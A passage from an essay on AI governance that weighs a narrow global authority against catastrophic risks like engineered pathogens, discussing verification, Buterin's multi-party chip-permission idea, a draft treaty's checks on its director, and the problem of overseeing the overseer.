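| The total | Slow databases, noise, lost wages | The harm grows slightly | Measurement, with fees or limits for most users |
| The weakest link | Engineered pathogens, agents that copy themselves | Everyone may be in danger | A minimum standard that covers everybody |
| The best effort | Software fixes, vaccines | Nothing, if someone else succeeds | Shared funding for several independent attempts |

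Most real dangers mix these. In a pandemic, the pathogen's release depends on the weakest link, its spread depends on how much contact people have in total, and the vaccine depends on the best laboratory. Whether a danger is a weakest-link one can also change. With better filters, a pathogen that would have killed millions might infect people in only one building.

### One authority for a few dangers

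Hirshleifer's distinction supports a middle position, in which a global authority deals with a few weakest-link dangers and local bodies handle everything else. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that imagines a world with superintelligent AI, describes such an arrangement. An international institution sets a few strict laws for nearly all powerful AI systems, such as never making a dangerous pathogen. Users can adjust much else about these systems but can't override the laws. The essay assumes that people have already solved the technical and political problems, so it doesn't explain how to reach this arrangement.

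Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a proposal at the Security Council that was closer to present politics. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as one against using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify that others are keeping their promises, Xinhua reports. Verification is the difficult part, as earlier weapons treaties show. The convention that has banned biological weapons since 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. Chemical weapons have an international inspectorate, but it can't make an AI company hand over its test results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

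Even a narrow authority may need broad access. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is useful for almost everything and that anyone can copy many advanced models, whereas uranium is scarce and has few uses. An authority would have to read everyone's conversations to be certain that nobody ever asked a model for help with a pathogen. Watching only DNA suppliers and large data centres would be much less intrusive but would miss some plots. In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures, but warns that they protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily.

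I expect the middle position, a narrow authority, to fail most often over which dangers count as global. Governments might call ordinary crime or dissent a global danger to use the authority's powers, while companies would try to have real dangers classed as local. The authority would also do nothing about high prices or a slow loss of human influence.

### Who would oversee the overseer?

Thomas Hobbes's sovereign answers to nobody on earth. John Locke objected in 1689 that people who accept such a ruler protect themselves from one another but not from the ruler, who can do them far more harm. He compared them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

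The usual answer is to divide the overseer's power. For surveillance, Bostrom suggests systems that work only if several independent parties give permission and that reveal only what an investigator needs. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin proposed that industrial AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permission. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off only an enemy's computers. Together they could cause an enormous global nuisance, but none could gain an advantage over its rivals by misusing its signing key.

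The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has some protection of this kind. Its director serves a four-year term, which can be renewed once, and the council can remove the director from office. Emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. But the director can permit exceptions to the limit on training runs, and only the council can veto them. If the United States and China agreed, they could use these exceptions to keep advanced AI for themselves, and other members would have no vote to stop them.

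Members of an ordinary treaty can leave as a last resort. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so when a single country can endanger everyone, the freedom to leave may defeat the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues therefore want their coalition to be able to act even against countries that never joined. That would make the treaty much harder to escape, even for a country that left because the council had abused its power.
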